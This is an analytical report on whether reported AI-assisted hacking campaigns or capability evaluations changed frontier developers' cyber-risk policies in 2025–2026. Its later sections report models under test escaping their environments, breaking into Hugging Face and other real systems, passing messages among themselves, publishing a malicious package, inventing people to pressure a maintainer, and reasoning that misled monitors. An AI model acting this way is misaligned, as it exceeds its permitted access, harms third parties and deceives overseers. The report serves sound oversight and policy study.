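The gap has two reasonable defences, but both have limits. The first is that safety frameworks are for catastrophes, and stealing secrets from a few organisations is not one. But attackers can use the same techniques to prepare an attack on a power grid, and a group that can enter many networks at once has more chances to find one where it could do severe damage. The second is that attackers can use models that no American developer controls, as they did with a DeepSeek model in the October 2026 campaign that CrowdStrike described. This argument is weaker when a developer's own model is much better than the alternatives.

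A threshold that covered skilled groups could measure labour instead of expertise, for example how many more networks a professional team could break into with the model than without it. OpenAI already counts savings in labour, and Google DeepMind looks at reductions in cost. Testing this would be expensive because it would require experienced hackers, a control group without AI, and realistic networks with active defenders. Only two of the roughly 40 published cyber evaluations that the Forum lists, both from 2024, compare people working with and without AI.

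## Did the attacks or the evaluations move the developers?

The reported attacks seem to have changed how developers look for misuse, while tests of their own models changed their decisions about whether a model had reached a risk threshold and who could have access to it. The evidence is decent but not conclusive, because outsiders cannot see how a company reached a decision, and lawmakers, officials and customers were pressing the same companies at the same time.

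### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the reported attacks drove the changes. If so, developers would have acted soon after catching an attacker or reading about one, and would have cited the attack. Their new measures would target the methods attackers used, such as splitting a campaign into harmless-looking tasks. The companies whose models attackers had used would have changed most.

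If evaluations caused the changes, the changes should cluster around new models, and developers should cite test results when explaining them. The changes should appear above all in decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developers with the most capable models would change most, whether or not spies had used their services.

The attacks and the evaluations may also have changed different parts of developers' cyber risk posture. In that case, the attacks would explain monitoring, account bans and public reporting, and the evaluations would explain rulings and access rules. The same company could respond to both at once.

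The developers may instead have been responding mainly to law, politics and commerce. If so, changes should follow legal deadlines, hearings and product launches, and appear mostly where regulators, politicians and customers would notice them, in published frameworks and in products for defenders. The companies' stated reasons would be weak evidence of their motives, because a company under pressure can nearly always find a test score or an attack to cite.

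### The main changes and the reasons given

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocks, dividing it into three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models "block most cyber work" because the skills that help a defender fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its next model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model.

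| Date | Developer | Change | Layer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 Nov 2025 | Google | Banned accounts; strengthened classifiers and Gemini | Safeguards | Attackers on its own service |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Improved cyber classifiers; began work on early detection | Safeguards | The espionage campaign |
| 10 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Planned as though each new model could be High | Rulings | Rising capture-the-flag scores |
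| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | First treated a model as High; launched trusted access | Rulings, access | Could not rule out High after tests |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds | None specific to hacking |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Limited Mythos Preview to selected partners | Access | Hacking ability found in its own tests |
| 17 Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind | Kept its cyber threshold; recommended stronger protection of model weights | Thresholds | None specific to hacking |
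| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Released one model as Fable 5, with strict blocks, and Mythos 5, for vetted users | Safeguards, access | The model's capabilities |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Added a classifier against a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Safeguards | Amazon's findings, followed by US export controls |
| By Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Moved towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days | Safeguards | Attacks spread over many requests; hijacked accounts |
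| 7 Aug to 3 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Treated Astra as Critical; released it with strict limits for general users | Rulings, safeguards, access | Tests and expert judgement |
| 6 Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Created three levels of access for vetted professionals | Access | The same skills serve attack and defence |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed its next model by six weeks | Safeguards, access | Misuse classifiers not yet good enough |

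### Did the changes follow attacks or models?

The timing of the earliest changes suggests that the attacks, rather than the evaluations, prompted them. Google and Anthropic caught people misusing their models in the summer and early autumn of 2025, and by November both had tightened their safeguards against the methods they had seen.

From February onwards, the changes mostly coincide with new models. This seems to support the explanation that evaluations moved the developers, but developers only issue a risk ruling when they have a model to assess. If the espionage campaign had made OpenAI's leaders more cautious in November, outsiders might still have seen no sign of it until the next release.

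OpenAI's December statement is more revealing because it concerned future models in general. The espionage campaign was public by then and could have influenced it, but the statement's forecast first appeared in a system card of 18 November, five days after Anthropic announced the campaign. OpenAI could have added a sentence to the card in that time, but five days is very little time for a large company to rethink its approach to hacking.

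In February 2026, three months after describing the most autonomous espionage campaign anyone had reported, Anthropic removed cyber operations from its main safety policy. This is the strongest evidence against the view that the attacks drove changes in developers' risk posture. Anthropic may have decided that better monitoring was the right response to such campaigns, but even then, the attack did not have the expected effect of tightening the written policy.

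### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of motive

Developers cited attackers as the reason for only three of the changes in the table, and all three are safeguards. The rulings all rest on tests of what a model can do. Taken at face value, the developers' stated reasons support the idea that attacks and evaluations changed different layers of their risk posture.

The reasons given in system cards should not be taken entirely at face value. A developer has to explain its decisions in the terms of its own framework, which are about capability. Even if an attack had badly frightened the executive who approved a system card, the card would still be full of test scores.

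Companies also have an interest in citing a model's hacking ability rather than its use by spies, because a warning about that ability can also advertise the model. OpenAI had another reason not to mention the espionage campaign, since citing it would have meant relying on a competitor's unverified report.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release, and the public record does not establish why. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz thought the model might be too specialised to sell, but also that Anthropic might consider it too dangerous or fear that releasing it would speed up competitors.

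A company's stated reason deserves more weight when giving it is against the company's interests. To explain the November delay, Amodei had to admit, shortly before a product launch, that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough.

### Which layers changed, and at which companies?

No attack is known to have led a developer to rule on whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind comes closest, with a provision that information about incidents may lead it to update the safeguards on models that have already reached one of its capability levels.

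But evaluations changed safeguards as well as rulings. OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.3-Codex came with the High ruling, and Anthropic built much stricter classifiers for Fable 5 because the model was more capable. Misuse classifiers therefore have at least two causes, the attacks and the evaluations. The argument that the attacks moved developers is strongest for measures against campaigns spread over time and many accounts, because testing a single model in a practice network would not reveal that problem.

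Comparing companies also suggests that attacks on a company's own service did not drive its formal policy. By November 2025, Anthropic and Google had both disclosed serious misuse of their own models. OpenAI had also reported hackers using ChatGPT, but no campaign in which a model did most of the work. If attacks had driven policy, Anthropic's should have changed the most and OpenAI's the least. Instead, OpenAI applied two thresholds for the first time, Google DeepMind left its cyber threshold unchanged, and Anthropic deleted its existing entry.

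This comparison covers three companies that started with different policies. OpenAI had cyber thresholds that a model could cross. Anthropic had none, so neither a test nor an attack could have led it to rule that a model had crossed one. The other large developers, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, disclosed no comparable campaign and are not known to have changed much, which fits the attack explanation. But they also published little about how well their models could hack, so the evaluation explanation might fit equally well.

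### Laws and lawmakers

Two sets of rules on catastrophic AI risk were finished before the November reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists "cyber offence" among four risks that signatories must always assess for their most advanced models. The Act's duties for developers of such models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

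These rules give developers a good reason to have a framework that covers hacking. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes tiers for cyber offence, because of SB 53. The law may also have made it easier for Anthropic to drop cyber operations from its voluntary policy two months later, since the new framework covered them. Anthropic has not given this as a reason.

The rules explain the differences between companies much less well. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the EU code and are all subject to SB 53, yet their formal policies on hacking moved in different directions. SB 53 also has a high threshold for cyberattacks, which count as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The espionage campaign fell far short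 of that.

The companies also influenced lawmakers. Williams and Freund note that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Where a framework and a law are similar, lawmakers may therefore have copied the framework.

OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, acting on test results only a few days old. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers five days before the warning, but that deadline was set years earlier and would not explain why OpenAI acted so soon after the tests.

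Lawmakers' questions about the espionage campaign came too late to explain the first changes. Anthropic had already described its new safeguards when the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to the company on 26 November 2025, asking Amodei about the implications of the attack and how policymakers and AI companies could respond. OpenAI could have written its December statement with Congress in mind, since the statement came between the letter and the hearing, but the forecast behind it predates the letter.

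Political pressure was stronger in 2026. The clearest case is the extra classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the US government restricted the model. The November delay also has a political side. Johnson notes that it came less than a month after a midterm election marked by a backlash against AI, and that the House Democratic leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would let a federal body decide when developers must pause training. Delaying a model is a good way to show that pauses are practical, but the delay may also have been necessary for the reason Amodei gave.

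### The market for defence

Nearly every restriction came with something for defenders to use. In its December statement, OpenAI promoted Aardvark and trusted access, and Anthropic paired its limits on Mythos Preview with Project Glasswing. In October 2026, two days after expanding its programme for vetted professionals, Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission. Through it, the company offers its models and on-site engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and free security scans to open-source projects.

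A company might pair restrictions with products either to profit from scarcity or because it sincerely wants defenders to stay ahead of attackers, so the pairing does not reveal its motive. The companies' sacrifices are better evidence. Anthropic delayed its most capable models twice in 2026 and blocked large numbers of harmless requests from paying customers. A purely commercial strategy would probably have restricted fewer people for less time.

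Attackers created the need for more monitoring. Commercial concerns seem to have influenced the form of Anthropic's safeguards more than the decision to adopt them. Customers who had been promised that Anthropic would keep none of their data objected to its keeping data for 30 days. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that at the start of September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores no customer data but automatically monitors for misuse.

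### Models under test attack real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models undergoing hacking tests had gone on to attack real organisations without any person ordering it. Some or all of the models' usual safeguards had been turned off for the tests. The developers responded faster and more formally to these incidents than to the 2025 campaigns.

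OpenAI's case was the most serious. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a very difficult test in which models had to exploit flaws in software. AI agents that were supposed to work separately found previously unknown flaws in an internal OpenAI service, used them to reach the internet, and left messages for one another. While looking for the test's answers, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents kept attacking for days after finding the answer because they wrongly expected the grading software to check how they got it.

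Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later. One OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling the security problem in July did not know what that meant. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it described another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

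OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 test runs the company found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident where the model behaved worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

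Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave well. It revised that view in a fuller assessment, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A much wider search of about 481 million records confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

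AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI had deliberately connected to the internet. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press for its acceptance, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm, but said several cases had come close to causing it.

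### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's two-week pause in some training had ended by the end of August, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

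Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. The company paused its hacking tests and some training, then built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out. Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now isolate their systems, check that tasks can be solved, state what the model may attack and monitor it in real time. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access.

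Some of this work had begun earlier, for other reasons. In April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because it had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. Capability therefore explains much of Anthropic's internal security programme, while the incidents showed that the tests themselves were a gap in it.

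Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its formal misalignment rating in August. But in the passage of the risk report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says that its argument still supported a rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The incidents seem to have reduced Anthropic's confidence in its assessment more than they changed the assessment.

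The attacks did not lead Anthropic to set a cyber threshold. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list revised thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for hacking. OpenAI's Critical ruling on Astra came in the same weeks as the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI listed the break-in and Astra's abilities as separate reasons for its new controls. The break-in may still have made OpenAI's leaders more willing to act on a few days of test results.

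### Why did these incidents count for more?

One reason the evaluations influenced developers more than the attacks did is that the developers' frameworks took evaluation results into account. Anthropic already rated the risk from misaligned models but not the risk from people using Claude to attack others, so an espionage campaign could worry everyone at the company without affecting its risk report.

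The evidence was also better in 2026. In 2025 Anthropic saw only what passed through Claude and had to guess how much of the work the attackers' own software and staff had done. In 2026 the developers had full records of the models' actions and could rerun them with small changes. No human operators had helped choose the targets or approve the break-ins, so the models' contribution was harder to dispute.

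The incidents contradicted what the companies believed. Anthropic had presented the espionage campaign as a faster version of something it expected, but it admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that the break-in implied that the hacking abilities seen in tests also applied in the real world. Evidence that a company's methods have failed gives it more reason to revise its judgements than evidence that confirms a forecast.

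Responsibility probably mattered as well. A developer can respond to a customer's crime by banning the customer and pointing to the deception that got past its safeguards, but it has no customer to ban when its own test breaks into another company. It can also stop its own tests at once, whereas no change to Anthropic's policy would have made Chinese intelligence stop looking for useful AI models.

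The 2025 reports may still have affected formal judgements, for example by making staff more willing to believe that the test results mattered. Such an effect would be hard to detect in published documents. The 2026 incidents show that a developer can change training, testing and a published rating within weeks of a real event when it wants to, so slow procedures alone are unlikely to explain the lack of a similar response in 2025.

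### What attacks and evaluations can show

Real attacks are the only direct evidence of what people want to do with a model and how they go about it. Anthropic argues that the greater danger is AI helping attackers at every stage, so that they can hit more targets faster with fewer resources, and that commentators worry too much about AI writing exploits in bulk. Laboratory tests built around finding a single flaw would miss much of the help AI gives across an attack. Real attacks also show which safeguards fail against determined attackers, as in 2025, when attackers got past safeguards by falsely claiming that they were doing authorised testing.

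Evidence from attacks arrives after the harm has started. It concerns models already on sale, often older ones, and has the selection problems of threat reports. Outsiders can rarely check it.

Evaluations can be done before release, and other people can repeat them. When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a large advance, AISI could run its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the espionage campaign in the same way. This is a fair reason to rely on evaluations for a formal ruling. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises basing rulings on several tests and using incidents mainly to decide what to test.

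Most practice networks have no defenders, and a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real. Monitors can also make the same mistake as the model they check. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the targets were simulated.

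The break-in at Hugging Face began as an evaluation and became an attack on a live company. The company's security team fought back, so the incident provided evidence from a contest with real defenders, which tests usually lack. No responsible tester would seek that evidence again. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have adopted remedies, including sealed networks and explicit limits on what a model may access, that make hacking tests safer but less like the conditions real attackers work in. AISI had allowed internet access because capable human attackers have it, and it is now trying to build finer controls that keep some of that realism.
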